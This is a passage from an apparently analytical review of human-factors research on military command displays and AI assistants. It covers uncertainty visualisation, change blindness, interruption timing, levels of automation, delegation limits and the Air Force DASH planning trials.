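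An ellipse, like a score, needs a stated meaning. If errors follow the usual bell curve, an ellipse that contains the target 95 per cent of the time is about twice as wide as one that contains it half the time, and covers more than four times the area. In *Graphic Representations of Uncertainty within Sub-Surface Environments* (Brolese, 2005), 24 students hunted a submarine with ellipses of 50, 75, 95 or 99 per cent, with no ellipse, or with a table. Most measures hardly differed, but the students set the best upper and lower limits on the range with the 95 and 99 per cent ellipses. Larger ellipses overlap more, however, when there are several targets.

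On land, St. John and colleagues tested ways of showing where enemy units might be in six hours. Twenty-eight Marines studied a map for five minutes and then redrew it from memory. Some maps had outlines around the ground each unit could reach, some had arrows with notches marking two and four hours, some had text, and some had none of these. The Marines recalled the direction of movement better with arrows or outlines than with text. Many wanted both, with the outline showing where a unit could go and the arrow showing where it was likely to go. Each group had only about seven Marines, and remembering a map well does not guarantee a good decision.

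In the largest recent experiment on positions, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues had 120 people, none of them soldiers, correct the boxes that software had drawn around objects in street photographs. Half saw box edges coloured on a scale from blue (certain) to red (uncertain). This group placed the boxes slightly more accurately (89.0 per cent overlap with the true outlines, against 88.3) and took 7.2 per cent less time, although the time saving was only borderline significant. Without the colours, people tended to adjust boxes that were already good and leave the doubtful ones alone. The colours helped people see which boxes to check, and a staff checking hundreds of AI detections needs the same help.

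### How people use an AI's confidence

Percentages on a tactical map help only if officers read them. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing the certainty of an AI's target identifications on TAK, a military digital map. One used permanent labels, and the other used dots that showed details when the user pointed at them. The experimenters paused a simulated battle at decision points to test situation awareness, which was highest with the labels. The published summary describes the sample as small without giving a number, so the result is only tentative evidence. The labels might also lose their advantage on a map with sixty units.

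People can learn to allow for an AI's misleading confidence scores if they find out each time whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were correct from its confidence alone. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 87 per cent in the last ten of fifty. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a probable mistake, 44 per cent of people failed to learn it. A commander seldom gets such feedback, because nobody may ever check whether the "70% tank" was a tank. Exercises with known answers could provide this feedback.

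Correcting confidence scores to match the real probabilities barely changed how closely people followed them in two experiments by Nizri and colleagues, with 150 and 175 participants. The participants decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan. They followed the scores more closely when the researchers exaggerated them to offset people's habit of treating high probabilities as lower than they are. An 80 per cent chance might appear as 90, for example. That would be a bad trade-off for a commander, since the display would no longer show the real probability, and a staff officer who used the number in a calculation would get the wrong answer.

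Colours are simpler than numbers, but they hide differences within a band and exaggerate those across its edge. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) describes a study in which 104 people chose replies to customers' emails using an AI's ranking, with scores shown as either decimals or traffic lights. For two of the emails, the AI ranked the right reply second. When the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, the lights were yellow and red, and 84 per cent of people with lights chose correctly, against 96 per cent with decimals. When the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, both lights were yellow, and 88 per cent of people with lights chose correctly, against 66 per cent with decimals. Two emails are too few to establish which format is best, but they show how much can depend on where a designer puts the boundary between colours.

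Other recent work suggests that confidence displays mostly change how willing people are to accept advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Hedged wording made people accept less advice, whether it was good or bad. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which covers question answering with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. A confidence score is most useful to someone who can get information the AI lacks, such as a commander who can send a scout.

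The most worrying result comes from *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), which analysed the decisions of 29 US soldiers in virtual reality. The soldiers had to judge from an approaching figure's camouflage whether it was friendly or hostile. Some trials also showed a simulated AI threat estimate, as a bar or a row of ten dots. The estimates had little effect on the overall error rate, but they removed the soldiers' usual caution about calling a distant figure an enemy. For distant figures with unmixed camouflage, about 18 per cent of "enemy" calls were wrong without an estimate and 33 per cent with the dots, though the margins of error overlap. The soldiers seem to have relied on the estimate most at long range, where it was least accurate.

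### Whether doubt slows or confuses commanders

Block (2013), in *Reducing Cognitive Load Using Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization*, raises the objection that information about uncertainty uses up attention, which is scarce in battle. Markus and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people did have to slow down to process this information.

Most of the other evidence suggests that showing uncertainty does not slow decisions. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), 22 experienced air traffic operators identified aircraft from sensor data, and one of two groups saw uncertain positions as translucent circles and sensor accuracy as line thickness. That group took no longer and reported no more workload than the other. The submarine officers were nearly two minutes faster with graphics than with the table, though the difference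 could be due to chance. In *Project Convergence*, a Breaking Defense article on the US Army's trials, the director of the Army's AI task force said that showing information with the right level of confidence "actually accelerated the mission", though a programme's director is not a neutral judge of it.

Uncertainty displays seem more likely to change what people decide than how long they take. The air traffic operators who saw the uncertainty labelled more aircraft hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority, without becoming more accurate. They may have assumed the worst whenever the display showed uncertainty, which in air defence could lead operators to shoot down an airliner.

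Uncertainty may also lead less experienced officers to put off acting. St. John and colleagues gave 120 Marines three written battles in which the size of an enemy unit was known, roughly known or unknown. As uncertainty rose, Marines with little command post experience more often chose to wait for more information, while experienced ones did not. Decision times did not differ. The experiment varied how much the Marines knew, not whether a display showed the uncertainty, so it isn't evidence that designers should hide uncertainty. Waiting may also have been the right choice, since none of the options was marked as correct.

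A commander can limit both the delay and the shift in judgement by deciding beforehand how much certainty an action requires. In the earlier example of two routes, the one over the bridge is better whenever the chance that the bridge is standing is above 50 per cent. The choice is the same at 70 per cent as at 80, so the display can keep the figure in the background and highlight it only when it is close to 50 per cent. The threshold for a strike would be far higher, and the commander is responsible for setting it.

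### Misplaced faith in realistic displays

Realistic graphics can undo the work of showing uncertainty. Harvey Smallman and Mark St John, who compared flat and perspective maps, used the term "naive realism" for people's misplaced faith in displays that look like the real world. Chung and Wark found that satisfied users do not necessarily have better situation awareness, and that the uncertainty displays people like do not always help them decide.

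Suppose the software replaces the red diamond at the bridge with a detailed model of a tank, its turret facing the river, when the drone saw only four shapes under trees. The other details, including the type of tank and the direction of the gun, come from the graphics library, and an officer could easily plan an approach based on a turret direction that nobody has observed. A plain outline would be less misleading until someone confirms the details.

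Well-written text can mislead in the same way. If a language model writes "a tank platoon is guarding the bridge", it leaves out all four doubts, and the sentence reads as smoothly as a confirmed fact. The model could include them in one short sentence: "A drone filmed four vehicles, probably tanks, near the bridge at 0210."

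## When to alert, update or interrupt

A relevant, clear report that states its uncertainty accurately is still useless if the commander never looks at it. People miss many changes on a busy screen, especially after an interruption. Alerts can help, but each alert is also an interruption. In an experiment published in 2026, people ran a simulated convoy mission better when the display pointed out changes they had not looked at. But in one air-defence simulation, a running list of changes made busy people perform worse.

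### Why people miss changes on the screen

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change in a scene. When psychologists show people two pictures that differ in one prominent object, a short blank screen between the pictures makes the difference hard to find. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, many people counting basketball passes in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk in, beat their chest and leave.

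People often miss changes on military displays. DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, used a naval display with only eight objects of interest. On nearly a third of the trials, people needed two or more tries to pick out the one that had changed. *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* describes a similar test on a military map. People noticed 79.6 per cent of changes that happened alone, but 69.3 per cent when two other changes happened at the same moment, and they caught all three only 37 per cent of the time. They were also worse at noticing that an icon had disappeared than that one had appeared, so a commander may overlook a unit that has dropped off the map.

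Interruptions make changes on a screen harder to notice, because returning users have to compare it with their memory of how it looked before, and people remember few of the details. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) summarises air-defence experiments in which people missed up to 48 per cent of the significant changes during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds, compared with 30 per cent while watching continuously. People also overestimate how many changes they would notice, which may be why most displays show only the current situation and leave users to work out what is new.

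### From a change to a confirmed alert

Suppose the engineer at the ford measures again at four o'clock and finds the water 85 centimetres deep. The water has risen 15 centimetres in an hour instead of 10, so the ford will close to trucks at five, not six, and the trucks must start crossing by half past four. The commander is on the radio to the company at the bridge. An alerting system must complete five steps before this measurement changes the plan.

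| Step | At the river | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the change | Water is 5 cm above the forecast | Software compares the depth only with a fixed limit of one metre |
| Judge its importance | Ford closes before the trucks are due | Software has no link between the ford and the plan |
| Estimate whether the commander has seen it | Commander has been looking at the bridge | Commander looks at the ford without taking in the number |
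| Choose a cue | Spoken message when the radio falls silent | Cue is out of view, or cuts into an order |
| Confirm receipt | Commander brings the trucks' start forward | Someone clicks "OK" without reading |

The first step can be fairly crude. St. John and Smallman recommend simple "trip wires" that draw attention to a possible problem and leave the assessment to the person.

In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe four ways to time an interruption: immediately, at a moment the person chooses, at a moment software chooses, or on a schedule. People perform better when they choose the moment themselves. If they have to respond at once, they deal with the interruption promptly but make more mistakes in their work.

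Software that chooses when to interrupt should aim for a pause between tasks. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites interviews with 24 software developers, who found the same code suggestion helpful at a natural pause and disruptive while they were typing. People in control rooms with open radio circuits already listen for a lull before they speak. An alert on a shared wall display needs more care than one on a personal screen, because it interrupts the whole staff.

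### When an interruption is worth its cost

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first published in 1999) gives a rule for email that applies equally well to a command post. An interruption is justified when the expected harm from waiting exceeds the expected harm from interrupting. The harm from waiting is the harm per minute of delay multiplied by the number of minutes until the person would have looked anyway. The harm from interrupting depends on what the person is probably doing.

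Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80 per cent chance that the new measurement at the ford is right. If it is, each minute of delay takes 3 points off the value of the mission, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without an interruption, the commander would next check the ford in 15 minutes. An interruption takes off 20 points if the commander is giving orders and 4 if the commander is only watching the map. If the software considers these equally likely, the expected loss from interrupting is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 points. At the same time, a routine report arrives that A Company's fuel has fallen from 80 to 78 per cent.

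| | Ford closes early | Fuel down slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it matters | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Loss per minute if it does | 3 | 2 |
| Minutes until the commander looks anyway | 15 | 15 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 36 | 1.5 |
| Expected cost of interrupting | 12 | 12 |
| Result | Interrupt | Leave in the log |

A short delay may be better than either choice. If the software can detect that the commander is giving an order that will take two more minutes, interrupting now loses 20 points. Waiting for the end of the order loses 4.8 points from the delay (2 minutes at an expected 2.4 points a minute) and 4 from the interruption, or 8.8 in total. If the expected loss were 10 points a minute, waiting would lose 24 points, and the software should interrupt immediately.

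Routine reports can also justify an interruption when they accumulate. Delaying ten reports like the one on fuel does a combined 15 points of harm, which would justify interrupting with a single summary if that interruption did only 12 or 13. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding the points this way overstates the harm when the messages overlap.

They assumed that each minute of delay causes the same loss, which suits email better than a river crossing. At the ford, a delay does little harm until about twenty past four, when there is barely time to get the trucks moving. Any delay after that loses nearly everything. Software that has the deadline can therefore hold the alert for a few minutes, but it must deliver the alert before the deadline passes.

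### Cues for changes that people have not looked at

The rule requires an estimate of whether the commander has already seen the change. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) used an eye tracker to estimate this. Its 25 participants, whose average age was 22, were mostly cadets at an American university. Each commanded a simulated mission to protect a political convoy travelling through hostile territory. Three simulated operators flew three drones each to search for missiles, and an air strike team destroyed the missiles they found. The commander watched three 70-inch screens and gave orders on a tabletop display, for example to hold the convoy or reroute it.

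Everyone played two scenarios, one with cues and one without, and about half had the cues first. A cue appeared only when a participant had not looked at the relevant part of the map display within three seconds of an important change. The cue was a warning message below the map, a communications indicator turning red, or a red box blinking around a late air strike on the timeline. Twice in each scenario, the experimenters took participants away to solve map problems and then brought them back to a decision.

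The score ran from 0 to 100, with 50 per cent based on the convoy's remaining health, 35 per cent on completion time and 15 per cent on the reporting of late strikes. Participants scored significantly higher with the cues (p = 0.013). The paper graphs the average scores without stating them, but its test statistic implies a large effect, with the cues accounting for about a quarter of the variation that the other factors don't explain.

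Only the participants who had the cues in their second scenario improved significantly with them. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may help trained people more than beginners. A simpler explanation is that practice and the cues helped by similar amounts. People who had the cues second would then have had both benefits in the same scenario, while those who had them first would have had one benefit in each, so the two cancelled out. Because the experiment balanced the order, its overall result would still be a fair estimate of the cues' effect.

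The eye tracker also recorded where people looked. With the cues, they spent less time on the bar showing the convoy's health.

| Gaze on the convoy's health bar (median) | Without cues | With cues | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 19.0 seconds | 13.2 seconds | 0.41 |
| Length of each look | 0.34 seconds | 0.30 seconds | 0.52 |

Jei and colleagues suggest that people without cues checked the bar more because their convoys were in worse trouble, so poor performance may have caused the extra checking rather than the reverse. The evidence is also weak, because these were the only two significant results out of 16 gaze comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. The cues did not significantly shorten the time to the first decision after an interruption. The median time was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without for complex decisions, and 5 with cues and 4 without for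 simple ones.

In the paper's most surprising finding, 22 of the 25 participants (88 per cent) said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues suggest that information may influence decisions unconsciously. But the interviewers asked whether anything had differed between the two scenarios, and several people described reacting to the messages about destroyed drones. Most participants probably saw the messages and took them for a normal part of the display. The finding is good evidence that the cues did not annoy people, but we can infer little from it about unconscious influence.

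People can miss a visual cue when they are looking at another screen, so a follow-up study with 35 participants added a beep and a spoken message. Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, estimate that adding sound raised scores by 8.8 points over visual cues alone. Given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 18 points. The researchers also used an automatic procedure to choose the variables in their model, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

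With sound, participants noticed 64.3 per cent of major events before any cue appeared, compared with 45.8 per cent without it. The beeps may have kept them more alert. In this version, cues also appeared when someone looked at an event but took no action, which is a way of checking receipt. Cues appeared about equally often with and without sound, so people noticed more events but did not act sooner. Jei and colleagues conclude that a cue should also suggest what to do.

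### Displays that rearrange themselves

A cue adds something to a display that otherwise stays the same, while an adaptive display changes its layout to suit the situation or the user's workload. *TECRA* (de Visser, LeGoullon and colleagues, 2010) describes an adaptive display designed for US Army commanders who use the Raven, a small hand-launched drone. Those commanders had only the drone's video, overlaid with flight data, and had to radio the operators for anything else.

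The prototype has three layouts. One enlarges the live video, one shows stored images for review, and one enlarges the map so the commander can propose a new route. The design calls for switching between them according to the type of mission, events during the flight and the commander's habits. When the operator sets the drone to circle a suspicious car, for example, the commander's screen would switch to live video. The aim was to balance workload, but the display doesn't measure it.

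The 50 per cent time saving is a prediction. The designers used a standard method that adds up how long an expert should need for each step of a task, and predicted a saving of 48 per cent for three tasks that took almost ten minutes on the old system. In a test, 12 untrained students answered 92 per cent of questions about the drone's speed, height, direction and next waypoint correctly with the prototype, and 38 per cent with the old display. They were no better at spotting target buildings with the prototype (69 per cent, against 68 per cent with the old display). De Visser and colleagues left the automatic switching for a later experiment, so these results support only the layout.

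Measuring workload directly is harder. Cummings and colleagues describe a laboratory system that used 43 bodily signals, including brain waves, to classify people's mental state with over 85 per cent accuracy. But such signals are noisy and differ greatly between people, and Cummings and colleagues thought the technology was not ready for operations. Software could also respond to high workload by taking over some of the work, which the next section covers.

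An unexpected change of layout can cancel the benefit of the new layout. The commander has to find everything again, and the switch can hide other changes, as the blank screen did in the laboratory experiments. If a symbol moves as the map shrinks, the commander will probably miss the movement. The Space Shuttle display described earlier avoided much of this problem by keeping its panels in the same arrangement and expanding only one. The drone display would be safer if it offered the live video through a button and switched only when the commander pressed it.

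### False alarms and unnecessary questions

False alarms do harm even when people recognise them at once. In the ford example, a correct alert saves 3 × 15 = 45 points and every alert, right or wrong, loses 12, so alerts are worth sending only if at least 27 per cent of them are right. When real targets are rare, even an accurate detector can come close to that limit, like the one in the previous section, whose alarms are right 32 per cent of the time. People who get many false alarms may also stop responding to real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

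Too many genuine alarms at once can be just as harmful. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators faced hundreds of alarms in a very short time. Cummings and colleagues recount that the operators settled on several wrong explanations and ignored information that did not fit. The alarms would have been more useful if software had grouped those with a common cause.

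AI assistants add a new kind of interruption by asking questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited eight language models to between one and three questions per task in simulated customer service. The limit reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73 per cent, and the models kept 86 to 94 per cent of their task-completion score. When the models also checked each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers, the demand on attention fell by another 13 per cent. The users were simulated, and a commander might well prefer a fourth question to a plan that is 10 per cent worse. But checking whether the commander has already answered, or whether the answer is in the database, avoids questions without making the plan worse.

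### Catching up after an interruption

Any alerting system will miss some changes, so commanders also need a way to review what they missed. In the experiments St. John and Smallman describe, instant replay was worse than no tool. People still had to spot the changes themselves, now at high speed, and they couldn't watch the live situation in the meantime. Red circles around changed aircraft showed where to look but not which change mattered most. St. John and Smallman developed a change log called CHEX, which lists each change in a table beside the map. Selecting a line circles the aircraft concerned. People took 29 per cent longer to find critical changes with the red circles than with CHEX.

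CHEX worked well when people only had to watch for changes. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) tested it in a simulation of a warship under air attack. In one experiment, 51 students had to classify aircraft and shoot down hostile ones while watching for aircraft that turned hostile. In another, 39 students only had to report the changes.

| | Full air-defence task | Reporting changes only |
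|---|---|---|
| Missed changes | No significant difference (14.9% with log, 13.2% without) | Fewer with the log |
| Mental load, out of 10 | 7.2 with log, 6.3 without | 6.0 with log, 7.2 without |
| Time spent looking at the log | 2.4% | 11.5% |

In the full task, hostile aircraft also hit the ship significantly more often when people had the log. It recorded all 33 changes in each four-minute scenario, though only 8 were critical, and busy people had no time to sort through them. They also missed more changes that they had looked at, which is a problem for cues based on gaze because an eye tracker would have counted those changes as seen.

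The log would probably do better if it put critical changes first and stayed out of the way until needed. St. John and Smallman found that people supervising a mission did better when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones stayed hidden until someone asked for them. They suggest that this extra clutter is worthwhile mainly for someone returning from an interruption, whose first job is to catch up. If the commander at the river had left the screen at four o'clock and come back twelve minutes later, the display might show:

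```
While you were away (0400-0412)
  Ford closes 0500, not 0600     trucks must start by 0430
  Tanks at the bridge            no new report since 0210
  14 other changes               open list
```

The second line reports no change, but it belongs there because the plan depends on the tanks staying at the bridge. Without it, the commander might assume that someone had checked.

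## Dividing the work between the commander and the assistant

After an alert, the commander still has to act, but an assistant could take over part of that work, for example by drafting the order that brings the trucks forward. How much this helps depends largely on how long people take to check and correct the assistant's output. In US Air Force trials in 2025, software drafted plans in seconds, and the best tool's plans were workable twice as often as plans made by people. But those people were unfamiliar with the problems, and the tool's developers had prepared its data by hand.

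### Four functions and ten levels

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does. In 2000 the researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers set this level separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | An officer radios the engineer for the depth of the ford | Software sends a drone to film a depth gauge every ten minutes |
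| Analysing | An officer works out when the ford will close | Software forecasts the time and updates it |
| Deciding | The commander compares the bridge and the ford | Software recommends the ford |
| Acting | An officer radios the order to the trucks | Software sends the order |

A system can automate one function almost completely and leave another to people. Software that combines reports and searches drone video mostly gathers and analyses information, while tools that draft courses of action take over part of the decision-making.

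For deciding and acting, the three used a ten-step scale that goes back to work by Sheridan in the 1970s. Applied to the river crossing, it looks like this:

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; people decide and act alone |
| 2 | Lists all the possible plans |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Sends the order if the commander approves |
| 6 | Sends the order unless the commander stops it within a set time |
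| 7 | Sends the order, then informs the commander |
| 8 | Sends the order and informs the commander only if asked |
| 9 | Sends the order and informs the commander only if its own rules require it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the commander |

A low number on this scale can give a false impression of human control. Suppose a commander approves every strike, which is level 5, but software has chosen the targets and written the only description of each. The commander can reject a target but has little basis for doing so. A designer would have to give the system's level for all four functions to describe it fairly.

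### Approving, vetoing and delegating

At level 5, which engineers call management by consent, the assistant acts only if the commander approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the commander objects. The two give the same result when the commander is watching, so the choice should depend on what happens when the commander is too busy to respond.

Suppose the assistant's proposals are right 90 per cent of the time (all numbers here are invented). Moving a drone from the bridge to the ford gains 5 points if the proposal is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. Acting without the commander's answer therefore gains 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 points on average, so the assistant can go ahead unless the commander vetoes the move. An artillery strike gains 10 points if the target is right but loses 500 if it turns out to be a civilian convoy. Acting without an answer then loses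 0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 10 = 41 points on average, so the strike should wait for the commander's approval, even though the assistant is equally accurate in both cases.

A veto also gives no control if its time limit is too short. For example, a commander might spend half of the time on three-minute radio calls, while the assistant allows 60 seconds for a veto. Two-thirds of the proposals that arrive during a call would arrive with more than a minute of it left, so one-third of all proposals would take effect before the commander was free to look at them. The software could stop the clock during calls, but then urgent actions would wait, as they do under approval.

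Delegation removes the need to answer each proposal. The commander gives the assistant a task and its limits in advance, and the assistant acts freely within them:

```
Task         Watch the ford and the bridge until 0630
May          Move the drone between them, change its height
May not      Fly east of the ridge
Ask first    Before bringing the drone back to change its battery
Report       Any movement of the tanks; water above 80 cm
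```

Commanders already work this way with subordinates, but a lieutenant who has heard the plan will realise that fog over the ford matters even if nobody mentioned fog. Software may keep filming the ford through the fog until half past six, because that breaks none of its rules. Written limits therefore need a general instruction to stop and ask when the task no longer serves its purpose, which the assistant can follow only if it has been given the purpose.

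### Assistants modelled on a staff

Some designers have modeled the division of work on a headquarters staff. *Cooperative Interface Agents for Networked Command, Control, and Communications* (Wood, Zaientz and Lickteig, 2006) describes a project for the US Army that built a "virtual command staff" for the commander of a company with both soldiers and robots. A tasking agent helped turn the commander's wishes into orders, a coordinating agent handled communication between units, and a monitoring agent tracked events. The designers wrote each agent's responsibilities, permissions and prohibitions in a formal language. This made it possible to verify how the agents would behave, which is much harder with instructions in ordinary English.

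Army officers used the prototype to command a simulated assault on an enemy compound. They completed the mission and positioned several unmanned sensors well. Most of their requests were for more automation of the same kind, but some officers wanted more control. Wood, Zaientz and Lickteig suspected that the officers who wanted more control found the automation unnecessary because the tasks were kept simple. The trial was meant to improve the prototype, so it is weak evidence that officers command better with such agents than without them.

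A recent South Korean design is more ambitious but has no test results. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose an "AI staff officer" that would cover planning from the first study of terrain and enemy to the choice of a plan. A language model would read the orders from higher headquarters, other models would combine maps, images and reports, and simulations would test each plan against likely enemy actions. Park and colleagues warn that a wrong prediction about the enemy leads to a wrong plan. If the software at the river wrongly predicted that the tanks would stay at the bridge, the battalion would meet them at the ford even if every later planning step were correct.

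### The work that delegation creates

Suppose the commander's post receives 40 requests an hour, for fuel, routes, medical help and so on, and each takes the commander one minute, for a total of 40 minutes. If an assistant handles 30 of them, the commander's remaining requests take 10 minutes, but someone has to check the assistant's answers, some of which will be wrong.

| Work for the commander | Minutes per hour |
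|---|---|
| Handling 10 requests personally | 10 |
| Checking 30 answers, 20 seconds each | 10 |
| Repairing 3 wrong answers, 2 minutes each | 6 |
| Total | 26 |

If no answer needed repair, the load would be 20 minutes. The assistant handles three quarters of the requests, but with three repairs it saves only 14 of the 40 minutes, about a third.

The commander spends 20 seconds checking each delegated request and, in one case out of ten, another two minutes repairing the answer, for an average of 32 seconds. Doing the task by hand takes 60 seconds. If the checking time stays the same, delegation stops saving time when a third of the answers need repair. If each check takes 50 seconds and the error rate stays at one in ten, a delegated request takes 62 seconds on average, which is slower than doing it by hand. A display that puts the reason and the source beside each answer can therefore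 save more time, by making answers quicker to check, than a somewhat more accurate model.

Setting up the delegation also takes time. If the commander needs ten minutes to write the task and its limits, and delegating saves 28 seconds per request, the commander recovers those ten minutes after 22 requests, or about three quarters of an hour. The setup is worth doing for a night of supply requests but not for a single river crossing, unless someone has prepared the limits beforehand.

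The commander could also check only some of the answers. Checking one in five would reduce the total load to about 13 minutes. But the commander would then find, on average, only 0.6 of the three wrong answers each hour, and the other 2.4 would go out to the troops. This may be acceptable for requests about rations.

A fall in measured workload can therefore be misleading. An officer who overlooks all three mistakes has a workload of 20 minutes, while one who finds and fixes them has 26. People tend to check less as they come to rely on a machine, so researchers who report lower workload should also report how many of the machine's mistakes people caught.

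### Changing the division during a battle

The best division of work in a quiet hour may not suit a battle. If requests rise from 40 to 80 an hour, a commander working alone would need 80 minutes to handle each hour's requests. If the assistant takes 60 of them and the rates of checking and repair stay the same, the commander's load is 52 minutes, which is heavy but possible.

Engineers call a system adaptive if it shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change. The commander can trigger the shift with a button, an event such as first contact with the enemy can trigger it, or software can estimate the commander's workload and respond. A button keeps the commander in charge but is one more thing to remember in a crisis. An event-based trigger is predictable, but a commander may be overloaded without any enemy contact.

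A less obvious fault of a rule based on the commander's workload is that it can pass tasks back and forth between the commander and the assistant. Suppose the assistant takes over 30 requests whenever the load exceeds 40 minutes an hour. When 42 requests bring the load to 42 minutes, the assistant steps in and the load falls to 28. Because this is below the limit, the assistant hands the tasks back, the load returns to 42 minutes, and the cycle repeats. The rule should instead count incoming requests, which don't fall when the assistant helps, or use a much lower limit for handing tasks back than for taking them over.

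If the software takes over tasks when the commander is busiest, the commander has the least time to check its work. It would be safer for the commander to agree beforehand which tasks the assistant may take, starting with those where a mistake does little harm. The screen should always show the current division, such as "Assistant: fuel, rations, drone at ford. You: movement, fires." Otherwise a request may go unanswered because the commander thinks the assistant is handling it. A commander who hands over a task can also be less aware of its status when taking it back.

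### A learning assistant in brigade staffs

In 2004, the US Army introduced Command Post of the Future, a system in which officers arrange and share their own maps and tables. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later paid for an assistant for it called the Personalized Assistant that Learns. The assistant was meant to manage routine tasks and information so that officers could concentrate on the most critical issues.

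Fischer's *The Impact of Automated Cognitive Assistants on Situational Awareness* reports the first study of the assistant's effectiveness. Twelve officers formed two teams representing brigade staffs. After training and a practical exam, each officer worked through one trial with the assistant and one with Command Post of the Future alone.

| Measure (average) | With the assistant | Without it |
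|---|---|---|
| Officers' rating of their situation awareness (lower is better) | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Score on situation awareness quizzes | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| Quality of the products they submitted | 2.89 | 2.53 |
| Time to submit them | 9 min 13 s | 10 min 0 s |

Every average favours the assistant, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The officers' own ratings came closest (p = 0.057). The gap of nearly 8 points in quiz scores looks more promising, at about one standard deviation. With twelve independent scores in each condition, such a gap would normally be significant, so Fischer's test probably used fewer scores or the gap varied a lot between officers. We can conclude almost nothing from the 47-second difference in speed, since individual times varied by several minutes.

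The study does not show whether the assistant helped. The only significant difference was that officers rated the support for their decisions higher in the second trial than in the first, whichever system they used (p = 0.048). Fischer takes this as a sign that officers value such systems more as they get used to them. But the questionnaire had six parts, and with that many comparisons one result of this size could easily arise by chance. Since the officers worked in only two teams, one helpful or difficult colleague could also have shifted several people's results.

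### The first two DASH trials

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The US Air Force divides command and control into 52 functions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site. In each DASH trial, software teams have about two weeks to build a tool for one function. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle, try the tool in a simulation.

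The April 2025 trial concerned which actions could be taken against a target. The Air Force reported that the tools made decision-making seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov, another news site. Practice with the first scenario would have made them faster in the second even without new software, though probably not seven times faster.

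In July the teams built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude gave figures for that trial in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*:

| | People | Software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a set of plans | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 |
| Plans in the set | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Time per plan | 320 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 |

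The last row explains why Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that AI produced plans about 400 times faster than humans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that recommendations came 16 times faster. His figure may include the time people spent working with the tool, which is the time that matters to a commander.

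Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The software was about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and fixing one algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 90 of every 300 plans are invalid, and a commander does not have time to read all 300 to find them.

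Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. Each part of such a plan looks sensible, so an officer who checks only that the weapon is available and within range will approve it. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that tools also gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message. Claude attributed some of the problems to the short preparation time, which was too brief to build in checks.

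The tools did help people think of unfamiliar options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he would automatically send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. An assistant that suggests the satellite is useful even if the officer does the rest of the planning.

### Plans from the best tool and from people in DASH 3

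In September 2025, battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain and AI tools each drew up courses of action for the same kinds of problem. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best tool. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that the tools were up to 90 per cent faster. But it also quotes Ohlund as saying that they needed under a minute, which would make them at least 95 per cent faster. The 90 and 97 per cent figures may come from different tools.

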